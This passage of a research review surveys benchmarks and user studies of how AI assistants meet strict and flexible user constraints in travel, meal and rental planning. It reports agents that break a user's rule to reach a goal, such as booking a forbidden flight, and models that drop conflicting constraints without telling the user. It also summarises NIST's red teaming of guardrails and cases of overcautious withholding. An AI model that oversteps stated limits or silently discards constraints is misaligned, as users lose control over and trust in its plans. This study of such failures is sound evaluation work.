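| Doubao-1.8-Pro | 8.67% | 18.00% | 4.00% | 10.00% |

Without soft constraints, GPT-5.2's share of feasible plans rose by 0.66 percentage points with text (one extra plan) and 2.0 points with images (three extra plans). The researchers conclude that soft constraints have limited impact on hard ones. This is fair for GPT-5.2, but Doubao-1.8-Pro, a ByteDance model, produced more than twice as many feasible plans without soft constraints. Averaged over the four models, the share of feasible plans rose from 18.2% to 22.2% with text and from 8.5% to 11.5% with images. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, since Gemini 3 Pro produced three fewer feasible plans even though its task had become easier.

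Both "soft" constraints here have a single right answer, so they are not flexible. One requires the model to choose the right tickets or menu items, such as a family pass instead of individual tickets, and calculate the exact price. The other requires it to pick the only hotel that fits the user's criteria. A traveller would see a wrong total as an error rather than an unmet preference. The constraints are soft only because a plan can get them wrong and still count as feasible.

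The experiment therefore shows how much the extra work interferes with timetabling, but not what happens when a preference conflicts with a strict constraint, for example when a user wants a long lunch before a museum booking at a fixed time.

The benchmark's other scores don't allow a direct comparison either. With text, GPT-5.2 met 78% of timing constraints and 85% of soft ones, but the soft-constraint figure covers only the one-third of its plans that were already feasible, so it doesn't show that soft constraints are easier.

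### Which constraint gives way

When constraints conflict, which ones an assistant drops may matter more to the user than how many. Vasileva tested 15 models on 444 writing requests that were impossible by design. One bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". The models met 28.2% of the individual constraints, and some were met far more often than the ones they conflicted with.

| Usually kept | How often | Usually given up | How often |
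|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | Avoid a letter that they contain | 0–7% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | Include certain numbers or equations | 0–4% |
| Alternate long and short sentences | 56% | Put sentences in order of length | 7% |

The first result hardly changed when Vasileva placed the contradiction among two to six other constraints. The models still included the required words 82–89% of the time and avoided the letter at most 4% of the time.

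These requests didn't rank their constraints by importance, so the models weren't following the user's priorities. Vasileva proposes that the models favour concrete demands over abstract ones, prohibitions over requirements, and natural prose over imposed structure. In two cases they also kept the constraint that needed more planning, such as solving an ordering puzzle, and broke a simpler one, but each of those results rests on only three requests.

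Most of the impossible requests contain many constraints rather than just two. In these requests, models avoided a forbidden word at least 90% of the time but hit an exact word count at most 7% of the time. Vasileva describes this as triage, in which models drop the hardest constraints first. But the models may not be choosing at all, because they often miss exact word counts even when a request is possible.

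Either explanation is bad for a user whose most important constraint is also the hardest to meet. If planning works the same way, an assistant that can't find an Italian restaurant with step-free access might keep the cuisine, which is easy to check, and drop the access requirement. Vasileva's scripts record only which constraints the answer meets, not whether the model told the user about the contradiction.

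### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models tell users when constraints conflict. The researchers wrote 100 instructions for tasks such as emails, plans and reviews, had GPT-4o add constraints, and then added one that contradicted an existing constraint. For example, one email had to have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators corrected the results and rewrote ambiguous conflicts, which produced 864 instructions with a single contradiction each.

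The stronger models usually answered correctly when asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 49%.

Models that could detect a conflict often didn't mention it when simply carrying out the instruction. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best but told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in 9% it went ahead and said how it had resolved the conflict. Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% with five or six.

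He and colleagues then told four of the models to check for conflicts and ask about any they found. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification.

| Model | One conflict, no prompt | One conflict, with prompt | No conflict, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

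The prompt nearly eliminated silence, but it also led the models to withhold answers often, even when nothing was wrong with the instructions. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at telling flawed instructions from sound ones. The much newer models in *ATLAS-Bench* recognised most unsatisfiable requests in the two districts with published figures.

He and colleagues also varied the order of the constraints for three kinds of conflict, putting the new constraint either before or after the one it contradicted. Models were more likely to follow a constraint when it came second. In Vasileva's ordinary requests, where the constraints were compatible, position made almost no difference.

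When two constraints conflict, following the later one is often sensible. Someone who writes "under £100 a night" and later "up to £150 is fine" has probably changed their mind. Following the later one is riskier when it is a passing preference and the earlier one is an allergy. In both cases the user would benefit from knowing that the assistant had dropped a constraint.

### Keeping the goal and dropping the rule

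Agents, which work through a task in many steps, may discover only partway through that they can't finish it within the rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied such situations in travel planning and other tasks. In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. It finds that every train arrives too late and books a flight as an exception.

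All five models obeyed fewer constraints when the researchers made the rules and the goal harder to reconcile. GPT-4o's adherence fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, but it achieved the goal more often (69.0%, up from 60.9%). Jiang and Tang interpret this as the agent breaking rules to reach the goal. This fits GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, but the other three models also reached the goal less often, so some of the decline may reflect harder tasks.

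A preliminary test based on *TravelPlanner* used longer tasks and less reliable tools. Under these conditions, agents' compliance with the user's stated constraints fell more than their compliance with unstated commonsense ones. An agent could still produce a plausible itinerary while ignoring more of what the traveller had asked for.

Whether a condition counts as a goal or a rule is partly the researchers' choice. A traveller could regard both "arrive by 09:00" and "no flights" as strict constraints. The request would then be impossible to satisfy, and the agent should let the traveller decide which condition to give up.

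### Preferences as quantities

The flexible constraints discussed so far are ones that an answer either meets or misses, but many preferences have no such threshold. A renter who says that cost matters most wants the lowest possible rent, and an assistant can serve that preference well or badly without breaking any rule.

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) measures how models handle strict and flexible constraints in the same test. The study uses 150 invented renters in New York, each with a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, the model sees 120 real listings that state the rent, number of bedrooms and commute, and recommends five. Forty listings meet all three constraints. The other 80 each break exactly one, usually by a small margin, such as a rent 5–20% over budget.

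Only 1.8% of the models' recommendations broke a strict constraint, compared with 66.6% of random picks, and only 0.08% were over budget. In *TravelEval*, by contrast, every model without tools for looking up prices exceeded the budget in most of its plans. Staying within budget is much easier in the renting task, because the model is given the rents and can judge each home separately. To plan a trip, it has to find many prices and keep their total under the limit.

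The models were much worse at choosing among the homes that qualified. To show this without guessing how a renter would weigh rent against commuting, Lo counts recommendations that are strictly dominated. Listing *b* dominates listing *a* if

$$\text{rent}_b < \text{rent}_a,\quad \text{commute}_b < \text{commute}_a,\quad \text{bedrooms}_b \ge \text{bedrooms}_a$$

For example, a one-bedroom flat that costs $3,900 a month and is 35 minutes from work is dominated if the same list has a one-bedroom flat for $3,000 that is 31 minutes away. The models' recommendations were dominated 39.0% of the time, and the better listing was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer. Random picks were dominated 55.1% of the time.

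The 39% figure depends heavily on how many qualifying homes are on the list. When Lo varied the size and make-up of the list, the share ranged from 17.6% to 51.1%. A dominated home could also be the better choice because of factors left out of the comparison, such as its condition or neighbourhood.

A second experiment avoids some of these problems by changing only the renter's stated priority and keeping the listings and their order the same. The median recommended rent shifted by $646 a month and the median commute by 12.3 minutes, both in the direction of that priority, so it clearly affected the recommendations. But when the renter said that rent mattered most, the recommended homes still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest that qualified.

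A renter who cares most about rent doesn't necessarily want the five cheapest homes, so Lo also tested an explicit instruction to put rent strictly first. This changed the result by only about $3 a month, and the margin of error ruled out an improvement of even $50. Vague wording is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

The number of options seems to matter more. When the models saw only homes that qualified, their five picks included the cheapest one 93.7% of the time with ten options but only 53.5% of the time with 80. Both rates are far above the 50% and 6% expected from random picks, but sorting the homes by rent would find the cheapest one every time. Using a more expensive model didn't help. GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 differ up to 45-fold in price, yet their rent gaps were within $3 of one another.

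Lo also reports that the models did worse than random selection on rent alone, with an average gap of $498 a month compared with $261 for random selection. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, since two thirds of the homes available to random selection don't qualify, and some of those are probably cheap because they are too small or too far away.

The dollar amounts may not apply to most renters, because the median listing in the sample cost 1.76 times the median rent of New Yorkers who had recently moved without rent assistance. The study also tests models ranking a fixed list, not consumer products that find their own listings. The general problem probably carries over, because those products still have to choose among the listings they find.

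Ordinary violation rates would not reveal this problem. About 98% of the recommendations met every strict constraint, so the models would look almost perfect by that measure. The renter would see five suitable homes and could not tell that a cheaper one with a shorter commute was on the same list.

### How users react to each kind of failure

Lee and colleagues used *U-Define*, their system for marking rules as hard or soft, to study how people respond when an assistant misses a strict or flexible constraint. The user enters the rules and a request, and the system proposes three plans. It lists the hard rules each plan breaks and gives the plan one to five stars for how well it follows the soft ones.

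Twelve everyday users planned a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each tried four versions of the system in random order: one with both hard and soft rules, one with only soft rules, one with only hard rules, and one with neither. They rated the version with both as more useful and satisfying than the versions with only hard rules or with neither. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the version with only soft rules, but users needed fewer rounds of corrections when the system had both. The version with only hard rules was also slow, because each formal check took about three minutes.

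Participants found failures on hard rules much more serious than failures on soft ones. One said that a missed soft rule was "fine" but that missing hard rules would "have big consequences". Another called the system's repeated failure to check a single hard rule "a deal breaker". Six of the 12 participants reported greater frustration when the system missed hard rules.

Some of this frustration was with the plan, and some was with the system for not enforcing rules it was supposed to enforce. In some cases, the system mistranslated a rule into logic or its checker missed a violation. Users who mark a rule as hard reasonably expect the system to enforce it, so a miss may feel worse than the same miss from an ordinary chatbot. Lee and colleagues therefore advise designers to use hard constraints sparingly. That may protect users' trust, but some constraints, such as a nut allergy, can't be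 relaxed.

Five participants found the explanations of soft-rule scores wordy or more like opinions than useful feedback. One questioned how a plan that broke hard rules could still get five stars.

Five of the 12 also changed a preference from soft to hard after seeing a plan that didn't satisfy it well enough. Their wishes may have become firmer, as happened to some of the travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed. They may also have learned that the system was more likely to satisfy a preference labelled "hard". If so, a system that often misses preferences will encourage users to overstate how strict their preferences are, making the labels a less reliable guide to what they would accept.

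In a second study, six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, used the full system for planning tasks from their own work. They relied mostly on hard rules and often left the soft ones blank. Many of their rules, such as staying within a $3,500 budget, required arithmetic that the system's logic couldn't express, so checks failed more often than in the first study. The professionals also rated the system's performance lower than the everyday users did. The ratings are weak evidence about current assistants because the two studies had only 18 participants in total and the system was built mainly on GPT-4. Participants' reactions to broken rules are more likely to apply to newer assistants, since they depend less on which model wrote the plan.

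## Human testers, expert reviewers and users

In most of the tests above, researchers wrote the requests, and a program or a judge model scored the answers. Some studies instead have people make the requests, judge the answers, or both. These studies are smaller and harder to repeat, but they can include constraints that people really have and reveal mistakes that only someone with the right knowledge would recognise.

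### The ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) describes ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation by NIST. Five organisations submitted seven chatbots, each built for one or more of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the user wants to know about a series without learning what happens. In Meal Planner, the user wants recipes or menus that suit their diet and tastes. In Pathfinder, the user wants help with a trip.

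NIST chose these scenarios as harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. A spoiler represents private or dangerous information that a chatbot should not reveal, an unsuitable recipe represents worse service for some groups, and a false travel tip represents confident falsehoods in general. The pilot was therefore not designed to measure how often assistants break users' constraints, although two of the three scenarios depend on such constraints.

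Each scenario has a guardrail, which an application can violate in either direction:

| Scenario | Releasing what is prohibited | Withholding what is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | revealing a plot twist or ending | refusing to describe the theme song |
| Meal Planner | suggesting food that does not meet the user's requirements | refusing to give a suitable recipe |
| Pathfinder | confidently stating a false travel fact | refusing to give correct travel information |

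Pathfinder's guardrail concerns only facts. A route that costs too much, or that a wheelchair user can't take, doesn't violate it as long as the application describes the route accurately. NIST originally planned something closer to a test of user constraints. *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, June 2024) gave an itinerary that was impossible within the user's time and budget as an example of failure. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, August 2024) no longer included that example.

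Meal Planner tests user constraints but doesn't distinguish strict ones from flexible ones. In the August plan's examples, a recipe with shellfish for someone who is allergic to it counts as one violation, and so does a meal that is too spicy or a restaurant that is too expensive.

Users also can't withdraw a constraint. A TV Spoilers application must withhold spoilers even from a user who asks directly, and a Meal Planner application must keep to the stated diet even if the user later asks for something that conflicts with it. This makes sense if a spoiler stands for private data, which nobody should get by repeating a request. But a viewer who decides to find out how a series ends has changed their mind, so an assistant that tells them hasn't broken a constraint that still applies.

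### Scripts, attacks and ordinary use

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In one, model testing, a script sent prepared prompts. All but one of the Meal Planner prompts are about making hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4th, with versions for a vegetarian, for eight people, for under $50, for someone with nut allergies, and for someone with coeliac disease, who can't eat gluten. A safe answer to the coeliac version has to replace ordinary buns and warn that some sausages contain wheat. Another prompt includes the preference "the more raw, the better", which conflicts with food safety.

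The prompts for TV Spoilers ask about the plot of *Friends* without spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22, and then about Chandler's and Monica's love interests. Chandler and Monica become a couple in the two-part finale that follows that episode, so a complete answer to either question would reveal this. The Pathfinder prompts ask for help planning a trip by public transport from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's Inner Harbor, and then add three friends to the trip, one of whom uses a wheelchair.

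Some Meal Planner prompts open with "Actually, this is what I meant", which could mean that the new request replaces the previous one or adds to it. If a script sends a request that mentions a nut allergy and then one that mentions coeliac disease in the same conversation, it is unclear whether the nut allergy still applies. Two annotators could reasonably disagree about whether a gluten-free recipe with almonds is a violation.

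In red teaming, people tried to make the applications fail. They could do this by getting a chatbot to include a forbidden ingredient or withhold food advice that the user was entitled to. For Pathfinder, NIST suggested trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

Field testing came closest to everyday use. Testers first chatted about any topic they liked, then used the applications to find out about a series, plan a meal and plan a trip, following their own preferences. They continued until they felt they had the information they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire about whether the answers were accurate and complete, whether the application had broken the scenario's rules, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

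Schwartz and colleagues scheduled the testing for September and October 2024, with volunteers from the US federal government as field testers. They hoped later rounds would involve hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports questionnaire results from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers in the much smaller pilot.

The rules also allowed applications to adapt to the user within a conversation but not to remember anything from one conversation to the next. The pilot therefore can't show whether chatbots keep applying outdated preferences from a saved profile, which Zhu and Yuan's results suggest may be a bigger risk than the conversation itself.

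### What the annotators found

Annotators then read the conversations and decided whether each one contained a guardrail violation. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Annotators had to pass a test before they started and received reference material, because identifying a spoiler requires knowing the plot. NIST did not tell them which kind of testing a conversation came from, although attacks are often easy to recognise. In a step called calibration, annotators discussed difficult cases and tried to settle disagreements by consensus instead of majority vote.

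Four annotators assessed risk in the 508 conversations, producing 964 labels, or nearly two per conversation. NIST gives these results for the question about guardrail violations:

| Decision | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | not listed |
| Question skipped | 223 | not listed |
| Violations as a share of clear decisions | 29.4% | 18.4% |

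Calibration seems to have removed many of the alleged violations. Merging duplicate labels on the same conversation would, alone, have cut both counts by about half. The number of "no violation" decisions did fall by about half, but the number of violations fell by nearly three quarters. Annotators may often have withdrawn a finding of a violation after discussing it, or they may have failed to agree on many of the alleged violations, which then dropped out of the count. Either way, the violation rate depends heavily on how the annotators reached their decisions.

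Annotators skipped the question about violations in 223 cases because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question, which appears to have asked whether the response addressed the user's query. This adds to the uncertainty, because some of these cases could have been violations: a response that ignores a reasonable query may be withholding something the user was entitled to.

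The sample is also fairly small. For a share *p̂* of *n* independent decisions, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96. With 49 violations in 267 decisions, the interval runs from 14.2% to 23.4%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several decisions may concern the same conversation, and many conversations involve the same application. If the 267 decisions came in pairs that always agreed, for example, there would be only about 134 independent results, and the interval would widen to roughly 13–26%.

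### Why 18.4% is not a rate for ordinary use

A figure that combines all three kinds of testing, however precise, would not show how often chatbots fail ordinary users. A pooled failure rate of 18% could come from rates of 18% both under attack and in ordinary use, or from 30% under attack and 6% in ordinary use if the sample had equal numbers of each.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary use causes fewer violations than attacks do. Greenberg and colleagues convert the annotators' labels to scores from 0 to 10 for three of the applications, one in each scenario. The violation score was lower in ordinary use than under attack for all three, by 0.5 points for the travel application, 1.7 for the meal planner and 2.1 for the TV application. Greenberg and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores and warn against using them to compare applications.

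The meal planner's violation score was highest with the scripted prompts, at 5.3, compared with 4.2 under attack and 2.5 in ordinary use. This may be partly chance, because there were few scripted conversations. But a script full of dietary restrictions may also be harder for the chatbot than a typical conversation about dinner, even when nobody is trying to make it fail.

The violations also can't give a rate for user constraints, because they include false travel facts, which break no constraint the user set, and cases in which a chatbot was too cautious. The applications also differ from general-purpose assistants, because their developers knew the guardrails and designed the applications to respect them. This should have made violations less common than in an ordinary chatbot from the same period, but the attacks should have made them more common. There is no good way to tell which effect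 was larger.

### What the testers noticed

Field testing could show whether a chatbot breaks a constraint and whether the user notices. Someone who asks for no spoilers may not realise that a detail is a spoiler until they watch the episode. Schwartz and colleagues planned to measure this "exposure-perception gap" by comparing the annotators' findings with the testers' answers to questionnaires.

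The published results don't show whether testers noticed the violations they encountered. Testers rated their agreement with a statement that the application had given them spoilers, food advice that conflicted with their requirements, or false travel information. The median answer was "strongly disagree" for the TV application and "disagree" for the other two, although annotators found some violations in ordinary use of all three. A median shows only the typical answer, so if a quarter of the testers had encountered a violation and all of them had noticed it, the median could still be "disagree".

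Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users of the meal planner may have missed faults that annotators saw. Their other explanations are that the model copes badly with single automated prompts and that the script doesn't reflect how people plan meals. But the annotators judged scripted conversations and the testers judged their own, so the two groups did not judge the same answers. To measure how far they disagree, researchers would need to compare each tester's judgement of a conversation with the annotators' judgement of the same one.

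### Meal plans for a strict medical limit

Dietary advice for people who are ill is a more demanding test, because small errors can matter and experts can check them. In *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans*, Kulu, Süzen and colleagues (2026) studied plans for people with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. A build-up of phenylalanine can damage the brain, but patients still need a small amount, so each has a prescribed daily intake.

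The researchers invented eight patients, from one-year-olds to pregnant women, with prescriptions of 200 to 750 mg a day. In February 2026, they had the ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write two one-day plans per patient, one from a prompt that gave the prescription and other clinical details, and one from a basic description of the patient. They then entered all 48 plans into nutrition software to calculate their actual nutrient content.

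| Prompt | Plans above the prescription | Plans below it | Average distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the prescription | 4 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 36.6% |
| Did not give it | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 36.9% |

Only the plans in the top row had a stated limit, and four of them (17%) exceeded it. Half as many plans were too high when the prompt gave the prescription as when it didn't, but with so few plans, this difference could easily be chance. The average distance from the prescription hardly changed, because more of the plans were too low. Counting only plans above the limit would miss these, although too little phenylalanine is also harmful.

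Half of the excessive plans were for one patient, a woman in the first three months of pregnancy. All six of her plans exceeded her prescribed 400 mg of phenylalanine, including the three from prompts that stated the prescription. For the other seven patients, one of 21 plans was too high when the prompt stated the prescription, compared with five of 21 when it didn't. High phenylalanine during pregnancy can harm the baby, so she was one of the patients for whom an excess mattered most. She was the only pregnant patient in the study, so the failures may have been concentrated in her plans by coincidence.

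Patients could not have caught the errors by checking the totals in the plans. The chatbots' phenylalanine figures differed from those the researchers calculated by an average of 30% for Claude, 53% for Gemini and 55% for ChatGPT, so a plan could appear to meet the limit when it didn't. The researchers' figures aren't exact either. When a chatbot recommended a special low-protein food that wasn't sold in Türkiye, where the study took place, the researchers used the closest local product.

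Three dietitians who specialise in such conditions also rated the plans, without knowing which chatbot or prompt had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, plans from the detailed prompts averaged 3.34 and the others 3.20, a small but statistically significant difference. The detailed prompts had not brought the plans closer to the prescribed phenylalanine on average, so the higher ratings evidently reflected something else, such as better clinical fit in other respects.

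The dietitians also disagreed considerably. Their individual ratings had a reliability of 0.30, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and averaging all three raised this to 0.57. Expert review is therefore not automatically a better standard than a program. A calculation is more reliable for checking a numerical limit, while an expert can judge whether a patient could realistically follow the plan. Kulu and colleagues did not ask dietitians to write plans for the same patients, so it is unknown how often human plans would have missed the prescription.

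### Allergies and other illnesses

Food allergies are a better example of the strict constraints that ordinary users state. According to the review *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, Niszczota and Rybicka asked ChatGPT for diets that avoided particular allergens. ChatGPT usually left the allergens out, but it included almond milk in a nut-free diet. A filter for the word "nut" would have missed this error. They tested an early version of ChatGPT, so the failure rate probably doesn't apply to current assistants.

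Most other studies of AI diets measure whether a plan suits a medical condition, which is broader than whether it follows the user's request. A person who says they have a liver disease has not stated every rule in the treatment guidelines, though they would reasonably expect a plan to follow them. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a study by Ponzo and colleagues in which nutrition experts found that ChatGPT's diets agreed with clinical guidelines between 55.5% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the disease. For patients with several illnesses, some of its recommendations contradicted one another. This resembles the difficulty with combined constraints in other tests, although here the illnesses themselves may require conflicting diets.

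*Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* covers diet plans for polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, a hormonal condition. All six plans from Gemini 2.5 Flash had too few calories by the study's criteria, and three had unclear portion sizes. Unclear portions make violations hard to identify, since "a serving of rice" could fit within a calorie limit or exceed it.

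Healthy users often set calorie targets too. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* describes an earlier comparison of weight-loss diets from ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Copilot, with targets between 1,400 and 1,800 kcal a day. The quality of the diets was generally acceptable, but their energy content differed noticeably from the targets.

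The same article cites a systematic review with more favourable results. Most studies in that review found ChatGPT's meal planning satisfactory overall, and in some it matched or outperformed human dietitians. This does not necessarily conflict with the results above, because an overall rating, like a per-constraint rate, can be good even if a few plans contain a dangerous ingredient.

The worst results come from intravenous feeding of critically ill patients. *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots' performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* compared chatbots' plans with pharmacists' reference plans. Every chatbot plan had at least one significant safety issue, and nearly a quarter had a critical one. Reviewers still judged about 10% of the plans acceptable without changes, so "significant" must include some problems they were willing to tolerate. Chatbots did better on the main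 nutrients, such as protein and fat, than on electrolytes and micronutrients. Few people would ask a consumer assistant for such a plan, and the results are weak evidence about ordinary requests such as dinner recipes. But as in the phenylketonuria study, a plan could look sensible overall and still get an important quantity wrong.

### Requirements that nobody questioned

People sometimes set constraints that make little sense, and a good adviser points this out. In interviews with Sun and colleagues, one travel agent described clients who wanted to visit the Maldives but had only four days, not realising how much of that time the flights would take. Another described clients who had bought tickets to Paris during the 2024 Olympics but wanted only to go sightseeing, when some of the sights would be closed to them. The agents said they question such plans and suggest alternatives.

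The AI tools in the same study rarely did this. In the summer of 2024, the eight travellers each spent about half an hour with Gemini and half an hour with Tripadvisor's trip planner. One told Gemini that he wanted to stay in and visit the north of an unfamiliar destination, but also listed a waterfall that turned out to be in the south. Gemini included the waterfall without mentioning the conflict. It therefore met one of his requests by breaking another, which he could have discovered only by checking a map.

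In another case, a traveller wanted a trip planned around a conference, and Gemini scheduled leisure activities during some of the conference hours. Sun and colleagues present this as a failure to recognise an unstated priority. A test that checked only explicit constraints might pass the plan, even though the traveller would not accept it. Following a stated preference too closely also caused problems. A traveller who had expressed a general interest in museums got four museum visits in three days.

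The travel agents handled vague requests by asking questions. When a client says they like hiking, one agent asks whether they mean easy walks, paved paths or mountain trails. Tripadvisor's planner instead offered broad categories to choose from, and it gave cycling routes to a traveller who had added "short trails". A brief question at the start could have prevented this, but an assistant that asks about every detail would soon become tiresome. He et al. found a similar problem when they told models to check for conflicts. The models then often asked for clarification when nothing was wrong.

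Travellers also had trouble telling whether a plan reflected their wishes. The agents explained how each choice related to what the client had said, for example by including a picture of the spa in the presentation if the spa was important. The tools often recommended places without giving reasons, so one traveller looked up each place to decide whether it was worth visiting. Explanations would make violations easier to find, though they would not prevent them. For example, a traveller could check a hotel's location if the plan listed "in the north" as the reason for choosing it.

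The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tools. Sun and colleagues watched people use the AI systems but relied on the agents' own accounts of their work, and they recruited agents with good online reviews. A less capable agent might also book the waterfall without comment. None of the travellers had used AI to plan a trip before, and the researchers wanted to learn how people plan, not to measure the tools' performance. The study shows how violations arise when a real person's wishes are vague or inconsistent, but it can't show how common they are.

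It also describes tools from 2024. The newer models in *ATLAS-Bench* often recognised unsatisfiable requests, so current assistants may be more likely to question an impossible trip. But those requests contain clear contradictions between strict constraints. To realise that four days are too few for the Maldives, an assistant has to consider whether the user would still want the trip if they knew how long the flights took.

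### Evidence from everyday use

The companies that run AI assistants are in the best position to know how often the assistants break users' constraints, because the companies can examine real conversations. But as Schwartz and colleagues point out, organisations that record how their AI systems perform in use rarely release the data for research. They also rarely collect it under the protocols researchers follow when studying people.

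Outsiders can instead use collections of reported incidents, which can show that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory. Schwartz and colleagues note, however, that the reports usually lack detail about how the problem arose and whom it affected. The reports also can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went well. Five hundred complaints about ignored instructions could come from a thousand conversations or from a billion.

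Complaints are a biased sample as well. People are more likely to report a serious, strange or funny failure than a minor one, such as a restaurant that was slightly too loud. They can't report what they never notice, such as the cheaper flat with a shorter commute that Lo's renters would have missed. Searching chat logs for messages like "I told you no flights" would have the same weakness. It would also pick up some mistaken complaints, in which the user had never mentioned the constraint or had later withdrawn it.

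A better estimate would start from a random sample of conversations in which users set constraints, whether or not anyone complained. Reviewers would have to work out which constraints were still in force and check the answers against prices, opening hours and ingredients on the day of the conversation. Even then, they might not be able to tell from a log whether the restaurant was quiet or whether the user went there. Asking users follow-up questions would help, much as the ARIA pilot combined annotators' labels with questionnaires.

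Data from such studies is difficult to share because conversations about meals and travel can reveal a person's illnesses, religion, finances and whereabouts. NIST planned to publish anonymised conversations from its evaluations, but Greenberg and colleagues released their code with example data instead of the real responses to protect participants.

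## How the tests are built and how far to trust them

A benchmark's failure rate depends on the assistant and on how researchers wrote the requests, labelled the constraints and scored the answers. Mistakes at any of these steps can make assistants look better or worse than they are.

### Writing requests that have an answer

Zhang and colleagues built *ATLAS-Bench* from searches that led the user to navigate to a place or view its page for more than five seconds. A language model, Qwen3.8-Max, kept the purpose, time and location of each search and added constraints that the place's records or reviews supported. If reviewers called a restaurant quiet, for example, the request might include "must be quiet". The assistant can answer with any place that meets the constraints, not only that restaurant.

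Two other models reviewed each request, and a third repaired awkward wording. After each batch, Qwen3.8-Max turned the problems they had found into checks for the next batch. Over ten rounds, a score for how well the requests could be traced to their original places rose from 0.143 to 0.897 out of 1.

Some of this improvement may come from fixing the checks rather than the requests. One early check matched evidence by place instead of by search, which mixed up separate searches for the same place. Another assumed that a request could be met unless something showed otherwise, which hid conflicts between constraints. If a mistake like that remains, the benchmark will penalise an assistant for correctly reporting that nothing qualifies. Zhang and colleagues rechecked every request against the final rules before release, although they relied partly on models for this too.

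Starting from the evidence also limits which constraints the requests contain. A wheelchair user needs step-free access whether or not any record mentions it, but this method adds that constraint only when there is evidence that a place has step-free access. Location, type of place and reputation among reviewers make up 48.9% of constraints. Some of these are probably easy to meet, which raises per-constraint scores. For example, an assistant will rarely suggest a museum to someone who wants a restaurant.

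Zhang and colleagues used models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families to help build the benchmark and also tested models from those families, which is another possible source of bias. Models from these families have the five highest success rates, but the four models from other companies have the four highest constraint satisfaction rates, so there is no clear sign of favouritism. The five models with the highest success rates also recommend more places per request, which could explain both results.

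### Uncertain labels

Human reviewers disputed 14 of the 133 strict/flexible labels they checked. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. The constraints came from 50 requests, so the disputed labels could affect up to 28% of the requests.

A recommendation with an undisclosed shortfall is unacceptable under either label, so a wrong label changes the verdict only when the assistant discloses the shortfall.

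Labelling errors also matter for the 196 unsatisfiable requests. If one of two conflicting constraints is really a preference, the assistant can satisfy the other and explain the compromise, but the benchmark would count that answer as wrong.

### Discarding unsuitable constraints

Canaverde and colleagues took the constraints for *SEQUOR* from a collection of a million real chats. They used three judge models to filter out unsuitable ones, testing each constraint on 100 tasks with a threshold of 70%:

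- To remove constraints that were often impossible to apply, they required each judge to find the constraint applicable to at least 70 tasks.
- To remove trivial constraints, they had models answer the tasks without seeing the constraint. Each judge had to find that at least 70% of the answers didn't meet it. "Answer in proper English" would fail this test.
- To remove subjective constraints, they had models answer with the constraint in view. All three judges had to agree on whether the answer met it in at least 70 tasks. "Write a creative response" is the kind of constraint they wanted to exclude.

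This left 1,446 constraints. A higher threshold would make the scores more reliable but leave fewer and less varied constraints. At 70%, a model that ignored a constraint could still meet it by accident up to 30% of the time, and the judges could disagree on up to 30% of answers. If their errors were independent, three judges who were each right 89% of the time would agree on about 70% of answers. But judge models may make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

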